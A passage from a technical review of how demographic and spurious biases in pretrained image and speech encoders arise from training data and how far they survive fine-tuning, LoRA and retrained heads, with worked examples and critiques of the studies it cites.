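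LibriSpeech, which is built from LibriVox audiobooks, supplied the 960 hours of speech used to pretrain the base wav2vec 2.0 model. *Don't speak too fast* (Meng, Chou and colleagues, 2021) describes it as gender-balanced, but it may still be unbalanced by age, accent or ethnicity. The volunteers who read for LibriVox probably include few children and few people who are still learning English.

### From counts to bias in the model

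Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether counts in the training data predict bias in models trained on that data. They took 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how much closer CLIP placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

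A straight line fitted to these two quantities explained 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. It explained 64% and 63% for two versions of Stable Diffusion, where bias meant the share of women in the pictures generated for each word. More flexible curves explained only one to three percentage points more. The researchers could not draw a conclusion about race because too few captions paired these words with people who were not White.

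This is good evidence that association bias follows the training data, at least for gender, but it is a correlation. Much of the web repeats the same stereotypes, so counts from one collection would probably predict the bias of an encoder trained on another. Stable Diffusion may be an example, since its training images came from LAION-5B and the counts came from LAION-400M. The result therefore doesn't show how much bias would disappear if someone changed the counts in the training data.

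### Filtering and the choice of dataset

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models with 55 architectures, trained on 26 datasets and ranging from 102 million to 5 billion weights. They gave each model 26 embedding association tests, which measured how strongly the model associated each of two categories with pleasant or unpleasant things. The pairs were flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, European Americans and African Americans, women and men, and young and old people. The tests covered all four combinations of images and text.

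The researchers chose the pleasant and unpleasant sets from pictures and words that people had already rated. The pleasant pictures were mostly lakes, dogs and babies. The unpleasant ones included fires, dead bodies and two Ku Klux Klan rallies. It is hard to know what an encoder's distance between a Klan rally and a Black or White face measures.

In 79% of the 3,406 results, the effect size $d$ had the same direction as the documented human association. The effects were largest in the non-human tests, averaging 1.34 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for instruments and weapons. The averages for gender (0.36), race (0.25) and age (0.01) were smaller and varied widely between models and between images and text.

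To find out what predicts $d$, the researchers fitted a regression of the form

$$d = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{weights}) + \beta_2\,\text{architecture} + \beta_3\,\text{dataset} + \beta_4 \log(\text{dataset size}) + u + \epsilon$$

Here $u$ gives each combination of test and modality its own baseline and its own response to model size and dataset size, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. The dataset had a significant effect, but architecture, model size and dataset size did not. The table shows the coefficient for each family of datasets that differed significantly from CC12M, which the researchers chose as the reference because they expected it to produce the least bias.

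| Dataset family | How its builders selected the pairs | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | A neural network trained to pick good pairs from CommonPool | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | Web crawl, with several filtered versions | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B | A mixture of public collections | 0.396 |
| WebLI | Web pairs in over 100 languages, filtered for noise | 0.387 |
| DataComp | Pairs from CommonPool, chosen partly by CLIP similarity | 0.360 |
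| OpenAI's CLIP data | Captions containing phrases from a fixed list, with a cap on each phrase | 0.351 |
| LAION | Pairs above a threshold of CLIP similarity | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | Web pairs balanced across a list of concepts | 0.314 |
| CC12M (reference) | Rule-based filters, with names of people replaced by a general marker | 0 |

The researchers conclude that filtering for quality tends to increase bias, and that filtering with a neural network increases it most. DFN's builders drew from the same pool as DataComp's, but DFN has a much higher coefficient, which supports this conclusion. The other results fit it less well. DataComp was filtered more than the broader CommonPool family but has a slightly lower coefficient, and CC12M's builders also filtered heavily. Bias probably depends more on what a filter selects for than on how strict it is. The datasets also differ in source, language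 and size, and the regression tests each family only against CC12M, so the order of the other eight is uncertain.

A bigger difficulty is that the regression gives each dataset a single coefficient across all 26 tests, eight of which involve no people. A filter that removes badly matched captions should help an encoder learn that flowers are pleasant and weapons are not, and that alone would raise the dataset's coefficient. The regression therefore does not establish that filtering strengthened the associations of any particular group.

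In the second half of the study, Ghate and colleagues compared $d$ with "downstream performance", their term for accuracy on VTAB+, a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks that includes recognising eye disease in medical photographs. This measure doesn't compare demographic groups, so a high score doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are spread evenly across them.

Model accuracy correlated positively with the strength of associations for instruments and weapons (0.71 to 0.82) and for flowers and insects (0.44 to 0.69). For race, the correlation was significant and positive only when both groups and attributes were images (0.35). For gender, it was negative in two of the four modality combinations (-0.51 and -0.27). The gender test scores a closer link between women and pleasantness as positive, so in those two combinations the more accurate models were relatively more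 favourable to men. The claim that bias rises with accuracy therefore holds mainly for the instrument-weapon and flower-insect tests.

### Balancing images and captions

Controlled experiments avoid these problems by changing only the data. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models at Google DeepMind for *CLIP the Bias* (2024). They trained each one on a billion image-caption pairs from WebLI, either as collected or after balancing.

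The balancing method gives each pair a weight $q$. Let $s$ be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a given gender and 0 otherwise, let $\pi$ be that gender's target share, and let $y$ be 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. The method looks for weights that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

$$\mathbb{E}[q(s-\pi)] = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[q(s-\pi)\,y] = 0$$

The first condition corrects underrepresentation, and the second removes the link between gender and occupation. The researchers then sampled pairs by weight, which discarded about a tenth of the data. In another version, they also removed the link between gender and words such as "computer" and "briefcase". They reasoned that a model might link pilots with men indirectly, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

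Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias. One test measured whether a model preferred the label "man" to "woman" for ordinary ImageNet pictures, few of which show people. This preference depended mostly on the data used last in training, even if that was only the final 10%. Associations between gender and occupation changed gradually with the time spent on balanced data, and it made little difference whether that data came first or last. The extra words reduced the preference for "man" but made the occupation associations worse, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

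The researchers also trained two models with a newer method, SigLIP, on ten billion examples each, after removing pairs whose captions matched the images poorly. They showed each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman, and had it choose which person had a given occupation. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where this gap was largest.

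| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the model trained on the original data chose one gender about 69% of the time for its most skewed occupation, and the model trained on balanced data did so about 65% of the time. So the data cause part of the association, but balancing removed only 12–28% of this measure. Some of the remainder may be due to flaws in the intervention. The gender and occupation labels were assigned automatically, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the version with the extra words, which had done worse on associations in the CLIP models. Indirect links like the cockpit one could account for more of the remainder.

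Balancing did not reduce these models' accuracy, and their zero-shot ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the earlier CLIP models, balancing improved classification but worsened image-caption matching. The researchers traced both effects to removing pictures of people, which are rare in the classification benchmarks and common in the matching ones.

### Changing the voices in speech data

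Experiments on speech have mostly found smaller effects. In 2021, Meng and colleagues pretrained two small encoders, TERA and APC, on 100-hour selections from LibriSpeech. Men's speech made up 0, 10, 20, 50, 80, 90 or 100% of each selection, with at least three random selections at each level. They trained linear heads on the frozen embeddings for five tasks, including emotion recognition on IEMOCAP.

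Encoders pretrained on only one gender usually performed worst. Those pretrained with 10–20% of the speech from the other gender matched, and sometimes outperformed, encoders pretrained on balanced data. In speaker identification, and in phoneme recognition with APC, accuracy on each gender fell quickly as the other gender's share of the pretraining speech approached 100%. Emotion recognition was less affected by the gender mix. This fits the idea that having a small share of the data does a group little harm when the two groups need similar features.

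Speaking rate mattered more, at least when the change was extreme. The researchers sped up one copy of a 100-hour selection to double speed and slowed another to half speed, without changing the pitch.

| Pretraining audio | Phoneme errors, TERA | Phoneme errors, APC | Emotion accuracy, TERA | Emotion accuracy, APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 49.6% | 50.5% | 54.0% | 56.9% |
| Double speed | 65.4% | 65.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% |
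| Half speed | 56.9% | 54.5% | 54.4% | 57.4% |

Doubling the speed also halves the length of a recording, which may explain part of the drop in performance. When the researchers selected LibriSpeech's naturally fastest and slowest sentences, phoneme and emotion recognition barely changed, though recognition of spoken commands was better with slow speech. Double-speed audiobooks are a poor model of naturally fast speech, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a large disparity between fast and slow talkers.

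TERA and APC had three layers each, and emotion accuracy was only 54–57%, so a better encoder might reveal effects that these did not. However, a French experiment with a larger type of encoder had a similar result. *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems*, published in 2022, tested wav2vec 2.0 encoders on transcription and translation after pretraining them on speech from men only, women only, or mixtures of both. The relative difference between results for women and men did not vary strongly with the mixture. Encoders pretrained on one gender did worse overall when they were fine-tuned for transcription. When the encoders were frozen, the one pretrained on a balanced mixture was not always the best.

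### Speech that is harder to model

Gender may be an easy case, because men and women pronounce words in much the same way. None of these experiments varied the share of pretraining data from children, non-native speakers or speakers of a minority dialect, the groups with the largest gaps in speech recognition.

The French-only encoder remains the best evidence that something other than the composition of the training data contributes to bias affecting non-native speakers of English. Herron and colleagues suggest looking at properties of individual speakers, such as cadence or how strongly they use a dialect, rather than group labels to find out what makes some speech harder to model.

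The evidence is weaker for children. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) found that children's sounds are more scattered and that training a probe on children alone does not help them. But that training changed only the probe's data, not the encoder's. Audiobooks, broadcasts and parliamentary debates contain mostly adult speech in any language, so the French and multilingual encoders may have had the same shortage of children's speech as the English ones. The greater scatter could come from that shortage, from children's less consistent pronunciation, or from both.

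Pretraining otherwise identical encoders with and without a large amount of children's speech would help separate these explanations. If children's speech is inherently harder to process, it would still lead to more errors even with an equal share of the data, and closing the gap might take more than an equal share. Herron and colleagues propose another test, using voice-generation software to alter one characteristic of a recording at a time and observing where in the encoder the embeddings begin to change.

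## When a bias survives training on a new task

An encoder's bias affects people only if it survives training on the new task. Whether it does depends on which weights the developer trains and what the new data contain. Fine-tuning can leave a bias in place because correcting it would not reduce error on the new data. If the developer freezes the encoder and trains only a new head, a bias can survive because the embeddings mix information about the task with information about the group.

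### Fine-tuning on data that lack a feature

Take a linear classifier that gives an input $x$ the probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ of having the label 1, where $w$ holds the weights and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One step of gradient descent on an example with label $y$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\bigl(y - \sigma(w \cdot x)\bigr)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything before the final $x$ is a single number, so the step can only move the weights along the direction of that example. After thousands of steps, the total change is still a weighted sum of the training examples, which mathematicians call staying within their span. Any direction at right angles to all the examples keeps exactly the weight it had before. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, used this argument to explain how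 a bias could outlast fine-tuning.

Suppose a classifier sorts faces into old (1) and young (0) from two numbers. The first measures wrinkles and is negative for smooth skin. The second is 1 for men and 0 for women. The pretraining data contained mostly older men and younger women, which left a weight of 1 on wrinkles and 2 on being male. The developer now fine-tunes on women only. For an older woman at (1, 0), the classifier's probability of "old" is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. With a learning rate of 1, the step is 0.27 times (1, 0), which raises the weight on wrinkles to 1.27 and leaves the weight on being male at 2. Later steps can't change that weight either, because the second number is 0 for every woman. If training stops when the weight on wrinkles reaches 4, the classifier still gives a young man about 7.4 times the odds of being old that it gives a young woman with equally smooth skin.

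| Young face | Input | Score | Probability of "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (-0.3, 0) | -1.2 | 23% |
| Man | (-0.3, 1) | 0.8 | 69% |

Training on more photographs of young men would directly lower the weight on being male. More photographs of women cannot lower that weight and can only reduce its effect by raising the weight on wrinkles, which would have to exceed 6.7 before the classifier classified this man correctly.

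Small datasets always leave some directions untouched, because $n$ examples span at most $n$ directions. With 200 clips and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the weights along at least 824 directions stay the same. This argument is weaker in practice because many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so unused weights gradually approach zero. Fine-tuning a deep network also changes its early layers, which can alter its response even to features absent from the new data.

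The argument also applies only to weights kept from pretraining, and a new head has none. If its weights start at zero, they stay within the span of the new data, so a direction absent from those data gets a weight of zero. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for the head that has the smallest weights among those that separate the training examples. A bias can therefore affect such a head's predictions only through features it learns to use for the new task.

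### Task and group information in the same feature

The encoder in the tool that flags angry callers might turn each clip into two numbers. The first, the mixed number, is the sum of an anger signal (1 for angry, -1 for calm) and a group signal (1 for group B, -1 for group A). The second, the group number, is a tenth of the group signal.

| Clip | Mixed number | Group number | Mixed number minus 10 × group number |
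|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, calm | -2 | -0.1 | -1 |
| Group A, angry | 0 | -0.1 | 1 |
| Group B, calm | 0 | 0.1 | -1 |
| Group B, angry | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |

A head trained on all four kinds of clip can cancel the mixture by subtracting ten times the group number, which recovers the anger signal exactly. This subtraction doesn't help a head trained only on group A, because the group number never varies in its training data. That head would put its boundary at -1 on the mixed number, halfway between group A's calm and angry clips, and would flag every caller from group B, calm or angry.

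If the encoder produced only the mixed number, balanced data would not help. Angry callers from group A and calm callers from group B would have the same embedding, so any head would give them the same label.

Real heads can also fail when cancelling is possible, because developers usually penalise large weights to keep a head from fitting noise. Suppose a developer fits the head by least squares on equal numbers of all four kinds of clip, with a target of 1 for angry and -1 for calm, and a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. The best weights are 0.50 and -0.45, whereas perfect cancelling needs 1 and -10. Angry clips from group B score 0.95, but those from group A score only 0.05, which is so close to the boundary at zero that a little noise would make the head miss many of them.

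Holstege and colleagues show that this happens in general. Rescale the data so that they vary equally in every direction, and let $v_j$ be the head's weight on direction $j$ after rescaling and $\lambda_j$ the original variance in that direction. The usual penalty on the weights then equals

$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $\tau$ sets its strength. Using a direction with little variance, such as the group number, is expensive. Doing the rescaling before training the head, which is called whitening, removes the extra cost. In the invented example, angry clips from both groups would score 0.91.

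The researchers tested whitening on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which only 56 of the 1,125 waterbirds used for training have land behind them. Whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the combination of bird and background that was classified least accurately. Results were similar for a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Whitening adds no information to the embeddings, so they already contained what was needed for better accuracy, and the ordinary head had used it poorly.

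*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) also found usable information in the embeddings of biased classifiers. It used composite images, each combining a photograph that determines the label with a second image that usually agrees with it. Even when a classifier got every image in its worst group wrong, a new linear head could still recover the correct feature from its embeddings. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found that deleting the numbers that carry the misleading feature is not enough, because the correct and misleading features are too thoroughly mixed across individual numbers. It proposed that a linear transformation could separate them.

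A new head sometimes recovers only part of the information it needs. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) joined photographs to handwritten digits that were misleadingly correlated with the labels. They then replaced either the photograph or the digit and measured how much of the change in the classifier's output came from the photograph.

| Classifier | Share of the effect due to the photograph |
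|---|---|
| Trained with misleading digits | 69.9% |
| Same, with the head retrained on balanced data | 81.6% |
| Same, with the averaging step also replaced and retrained | 95.2% |
| Trained with uninformative digits | 95.6% |

The averaging step just before the head combines features from all parts of the image. Individual locations mostly responded to either the photograph or the digit, but averaging merged the two. Many speech emotion classifiers also average their embeddings, over time instead of space. Replacing that step might help them less, because a speaker's age or accent affects the same moments of sound as their anger.

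### Biases that outlasted retraining

In July 2022, Salman and colleagues tested whether biases in a pretrained image network survive training on a new task. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in the ImageNet dataset, left the labels unchanged, and pretrained a ResNet-18 network on the modified dataset. They then trained the network on new tasks and measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified image made the network misclassify it. For comparison, they also tested a network pretrained on clean images.

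| Data for the new task | Frozen encoder, new head | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| No squares | Bias survives | Bias survives, but weaker |
| Squares spread evenly across classes | Bias partly survives | Bias disappears |

The lower row matters most for a developer who balances the training data. With a frozen encoder, balanced data could not fully remove the bias, probably because the square changes features that the head also needs to tell the classes apart.

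Putting squares on more of the dogs made the original network more sensitive to the squares, but had no clear effect on how much bias survived in the new classifiers. Architecture mattered more. When the researchers trained all the weights, every other architecture they tried was less affected by the square than ResNet-18. With frozen encoders, the bias survived in all of them.

A yellow square is an artificial bias, so the researchers also tested natural ones. In one set of pretraining photographs, dogs appeared with people and cats did not. The researchers then trained the network to tell cats from dogs on 970 photographs without any people. The classifier was still highly sensitive to the presence of a person, whether or not the encoder was frozen. The span argument predicts this because photographs without people provide no training signal to change the network's response to people.

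The experiment closest to demographic bias used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The researchers pretrained a network to tell old faces from young on 10,000 photographs in which men made up 80% of the old faces and 20% of the young ones. They then trained it for the same task on 10,000 other faces, half old and half young, using three versions of the dataset: women only, 80% women, and equal numbers of women and men. In every version, the classifier depended more on gender than one pretrained on balanced data, whether the encoder was frozen or all weights were trained. Some of the bias from pretraining remained even when the new data included 2,500 young men and 2,500 old women.

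Finally, the researchers looked for biases that nobody had planted or amplified. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and networks trained on it respond strongly to that pattern. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, has no such class. When the researchers laid a fence pattern over every CIFAR-10 test image, a network trained only on CIFAR-10 spread its predictions almost evenly over the ten classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet gave far too many images the same label, even after the researchers had trained all the networks' weights on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A yellow circle, which ImageNet networks associate with tennis balls, had a similar effect. Both patterns are crude, but the networks without pretraining were tested on the same altered images, so the patterns alone don't explain the skew.

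### Correcting a bias with new data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic about fine-tuning. To create a strongly biased starting point, they pretrained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women. For comparison, they pretrained three others to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network to detect 11 other attributes in CelebA, using 1,024 images per attribute.

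Bias here is the difference between women's and men's false-positive rates, the share of people without an attribute whom the classifier labels as having it. For seven of the 11 attributes, starting from the gender classifier produced no larger a gap than starting from the most biased of the other three models. The gap was larger for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

Correlation and salience help to explain which attributes were affected. Correlation is how strongly the attribute goes with one gender in the fine-tuning data. If most people with earrings are women, relying on gender improves accuracy during training, so fine-tuning tends to preserve that reliance. Salience is how easily a network learns the attribute compared with gender. Bags under the eyes are a subtle cue, while the network has already learned to recognise gender. A regression on 22 results found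 that both factors mattered, with effects of 2.19 for correlation (confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34), though the wide intervals make these estimates imprecise.

The third factor is the number of fine-tuning images. The gap no longer depended on the starting network after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A network trained from scratch had smaller gaps, but with so few images it was also much less accurate.

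More fine-tuning data did not always help. In a test on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the researchers kept only the half of the images in which the objects best predicted a person's gender. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 images to 10,000 widened the difference between the biased and comparison networks. The researchers suspect that the network kept relying on gender because it was so useful for predicting objects in those images.

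#### Changing the mix of the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky then asked how much a developer could achieve by changing who appears in the fine-tuning data. Women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in both the test data and the original fine-tuning data. They raised this share in the fine-tuning data only, either by swapping in different images or by weighting some existing images more heavily. The table shows the results for MoCo, an encoder pretrained without labels. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random person with eye bags above a random person without them, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

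| Women's share of the images with bags under the eyes | AUC, different images | False-positive gap, different images | AUC, reweighted | False-positive gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

With the share at 20%, among people without bags under their eyes, men were 46 percentage points more likely than women to be labeled as having them. Raising the share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without changing the AUC, and raising it to 40% nearly removed the gap with a small loss of accuracy. Reweighting reduced the gap less but required no new photographs.

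This small change brought a large improvement, but not all of the original gap came from the encoder. The fine-tuning data were heavily skewed toward men and would probably have produced a gap with any encoder. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a developer can reduce a classifier's total bias by changing the fine-tuning data than that the change erased what the encoder had learned.

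The researchers ran a similar test for underrepresentation. They treated pairs of facial attributes as two varieties of one class. For example, "light hair" could mean blond or brown. Some networks had seen only one variety in pretraining. After fine-tuning on 128 images, with the positive examples split evenly between varieties, these networks scored 0.124 lower in AUC on the unfamiliar variety than networks pretrained on it. With 1,024 images, the difference fell to 0.036. Raising the unfamiliar variety from 10% to 30% of the positive examples closed the gap in six of 12 pairs with 128 images, and in eight of 12 with 1,024.

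Another experiment used household objects from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. Each pretrained network then learned from 128 images, 90% from COCO, where most photographs show richer regions, and 10% from Dollar Street. An answer was correct if the right object was among the network's top five guesses. A network pretrained on ImageNet got 8.4% of the Dollar Street test images right, and one pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically varied dataset, got 13.1%. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 26 images, raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%.

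About 13 well-chosen images made up for a less suitable pretraining dataset. However, only the ImageNet network received the better fine-tuning data, and the GeoDE network might have improved with it too. Even the best network was wrong almost four times out of five.

### Why the two studies differ

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow square bias, which balanced data removed only when all the weights could change, but not the other results. The age-and-gender bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 faces, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed for the attribute whose bias was hardest to correct, and the fence bias survived full fine-tuning on 50,000 images.

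CIFAR-10's size makes little difference to the fence result because the dataset contains few or no chain-link fences. Wang and Russakovsky's face data always included both men and women, with and without the attribute, which provided the contrasts needed for training. A developer should therefore check whether the new data contain enough of the right examples, such as calm callers from the group that the tool tends to call angry, before counting the total number of examples.

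The age-and-gender result is harder to explain, because those data contained the right examples. One possible explanation is that Salman and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned their network for the same task, on data that linked gender directly to age. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise gender, but not to connect it with bags under the eyes. An existing link between group and label may be harder to undo than a general sensitivity to the group.

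*SWiFT* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It fine-tuned all the weights of models that had already learned strong spurious correlations, using rebalanced data. Fairness improved on some datasets but worsened on others. This result matters for developers who adapt someone else's finished emotion classifier instead of a general encoder such as WavLM. But the difference between the two earlier studies could also come from their architectures, and no experiment has varied only the link between the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks.

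Full fine-tuning does not always produce better features either. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses training a whole network on data with a spurious correlation, then retraining the head on data without it. Training the whole network helps if the genuine features predict the label with less noise than the spurious ones do, and hurts if they predict it with more noise. Emotion labels are noisy and speech encoders make gender easy to detect, so if anger and gender are correlated in a call centre's recordings, fine-tuning on those recordings could make the embeddings worse.

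Training on 4,096 images erased the effect of pretraining for one attribute, bags under the eyes, in posed photographs. The call centres in Spain had roughly three and five times that many labelled clips, but the photograph result is weak evidence about voices. In the speech encoders that Herron and colleagues tested, fine-tuning for speech recognition barely changed the gaps between groups.

### Transformers and adapters

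Both studies used convolutional networks for their main experiments, while WavLM, Whisper, DINOv2 and most versions of CLIP now in use are transformers. Direct tests on transformers are still rare. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes bias transfer as studied almost entirely in language models, with Salman and colleagues as the exception in vision. That description omits Wang and Russakovsky, but the literature is small.

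Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, ran the largest test with CLIP. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias, froze them, and connected each one to the same frozen language model through a two-layer network. They trained only this network, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on several datasets of questions and instructions about images. Then they compared each CLIP model's bias with the bias of the finished system when it answered questions and wrote captions.

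None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. The researchers suggest this is because training pulls every encoder's embeddings toward a form that suits the language model. The average similarity in how the ten models arranged the same photographs rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it.

So freezing the encoder does not guarantee that differences in bias survive. The connector could reshape the embeddings in ways a linear head cannot, and it was trained on far more data than most emotion classifiers are. The null result also doesn't rule out moderate links, because with only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant. And if all ten CLIP models shared a bias and passed it on equally, comparing them would not reveal it.

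Bias can also survive full fine-tuning in transformers, at least when it is unrelated to people. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that networks pretrained on ImageNet kept some of their reliance on an object's position in the picture after fine-tuning. The effect was modest, and networks trained from scratch relied on position slightly more than the pretrained ones.

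#### Training a small part of the encoder

Many developers now choose a compromise between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about a million weights. LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,384, because $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. The span argument does not hold exactly for LoRA, which usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. A feature absent from the new data still passes through the random values in $A$, so training can change the network's response to it, but nothing in the new data directs that change toward a fairer result.

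Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, found no consistent pattern of LoRA treating racial groups less equally than full fine-tuning, although so small a correction might be expected to leave more of the original bias in place. They compared the two methods on two vision transformers, which they trained to recognise gender and age in photographs of faces. With the smaller transformer, ViT-Base, LoRA was less accurate at recognising Black people's ages, and its error rates in recognising gender were less equal for Asian people. Both differences disappeared with the stronger Swin-v2-Large, and changing the rank had little effect. *FairLoRA* (2024) likewise found no systematic disadvantage to LoRA in vision models.

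Results for language models conflict. Ding and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the two they tested, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. But *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that models with low LoRA ranks kept more of their original toxicity after training meant to reduce it, and had larger accuracy gaps between majority and minority groups. The vision studies did not compare a biased encoder with an unbiased one, so their results cannot show how much of any remaining disparity came from pretraining.

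More recent work on LoRA addresses the question only indirectly. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) found that LoRA generally preserved substantially more of CLIP's zero-shot ability than full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. LoRA may therefore preserve more of CLIP's biases too, but the study did not measure them. In *FiLoRA* (2026), predictions from models trained with either LoRA or full fine-tuning changed substantially when the researchers removed misleading cues, so neither method reliably stops a model from using such cues.

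Bias may be especially likely to survive when the new dataset is very small. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) pretrained networks to recognise handwritten letters, then used LoRA to adapt them to rotated, noisy letters with 25 examples of each. The networks with the most pretraining adapted more slowly and ended up less accurate than those with less. If large speech encoders behave the same way, a few dozen clips per emotion might do little to change what they have already learned about a group, but this has not been tested. In medical imaging, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) audited small heads on frozen chest X-ray encoders and leaves open whether its findings would hold if the encoders were fine-tuned.

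## Whether bias measured in an encoder predicts bias in its classifiers

A company choosing a speech encoder for its call-centre tool might compare published bias scores and pick the encoder rated fairest. This works only if bias can pass from an encoder to a classifier and the score predicts how much will pass. The experiments with yellow squares and celebrity faces showed that bias can transfer, but the claim that a score predicts the amount is stronger and needs different evidence.

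If all the encoders had the same bias and passed it on in full, their bias scores would be identical and so useless for choosing between them. A score can also predict unfairness in a classifier even when the encoder passes on no bias. If the least accurate encoders had the highest scores, their classifiers might be the most unfair because they make the most mistakes.

The correlation has to be high before it helps much with a purchase. If the score and the classifier's bias follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$, then for two randomly chosen encoders

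$$P(\text{lower score goes with less biased classifier}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.3 gives the right choice 60% of the time, 0.6 gives 70%, and 0.9 gives 86%.

### The association test for speech

Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*, adapted the embedding association test to speech and checked its results against emotion classifiers. They tested 16 encoders: three versions each of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, and seven of Whisper.

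The pleasant and unpleasant recordings came from the Morgan Emotional Speech Set, in which six white American actors aged 19 to 21 read neutral sentences in a happy, sad, angry or calm voice. Ten listeners had rated the valence of its 1,800 clips. The researchers took each actor's ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated clips, which gave 60 of each kind. Each group of speakers being compared supplied 57 to 60 recordings, and in most comparisons both groups read the same text. To get one embedding per recording, the researchers averaged each layer's output over time and summed the results across layers.

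| Group closer to pleasant speech | Encoders |
|---|---|
| Young speakers, compared with old | 15 of 16 |
| US accents, compared with Korean | 15 of 16 |
| Women, compared with men | 14 of 16 |
| European Americans, compared with African Americans | 14 of 16 |
| Speakers without dysarthria (muscle weakness that affects speech), compared with speakers who have it | 14 of 16 |
| Human voices, compared with synthetic ones | 6 of 16 |

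People taking implicit association tests favour the first group in every row of the table. Slaughter and colleagues report that 79 of the 96 results (82%) matched this pattern, although the counts in the table add up to 78. Sixty-three of the 96 were significant at the 1% level, and 46 remained so after correcting for multiple tests.

The researchers then trained small classifier heads to predict valence from the encoders' outputs, using all 1,800 actors' clips, and ran them on the recordings of the six pairs of groups. In 66 of the 96 cases (69%), the group closer to pleasant speech in the encoder also received the higher average valence from the classifier. Nobody had rated the valence of these recordings, so the result does not show which group the classifiers got wrong more often.

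#### How much 69% agreement is worth

If each case were an independent coin flip, a result as far from 50% as 66 out of 96 would occur about three times in 10,000. But the encoders come from only four families, and all were tested on the same six sets of recordings. If encoders within a family always behaved alike, there would be 24 independent tests, and 69% agreement would have a $p$-value of about 0.07. The most cautious approach is to count each of the six comparisons as a single test. Averaged over the encoders, the association test and the classifiers agreed in five of the six; the exception was the comparison of human and synthetic voices. Agreement in at least five of six would occur by chance 11% of the time.

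Fifty per cent may also be the wrong baseline. Since 79 of the association scores point in the same direction, they would often agree with the classifiers by chance if most classifiers also favoured the groups that people favour. Based on the published totals, between 49 and 83 of the 96 classifiers could have favoured those groups, so the agreement expected by chance is between 51% and 74%. A buyer who ignored the encoders and always guessed that the classifier would share the human bias would have been right between 49 and 83 times, compared with 66 times for the association score.

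The most serious problem is the shared set of actors. A little algebra turns a recording's association score into

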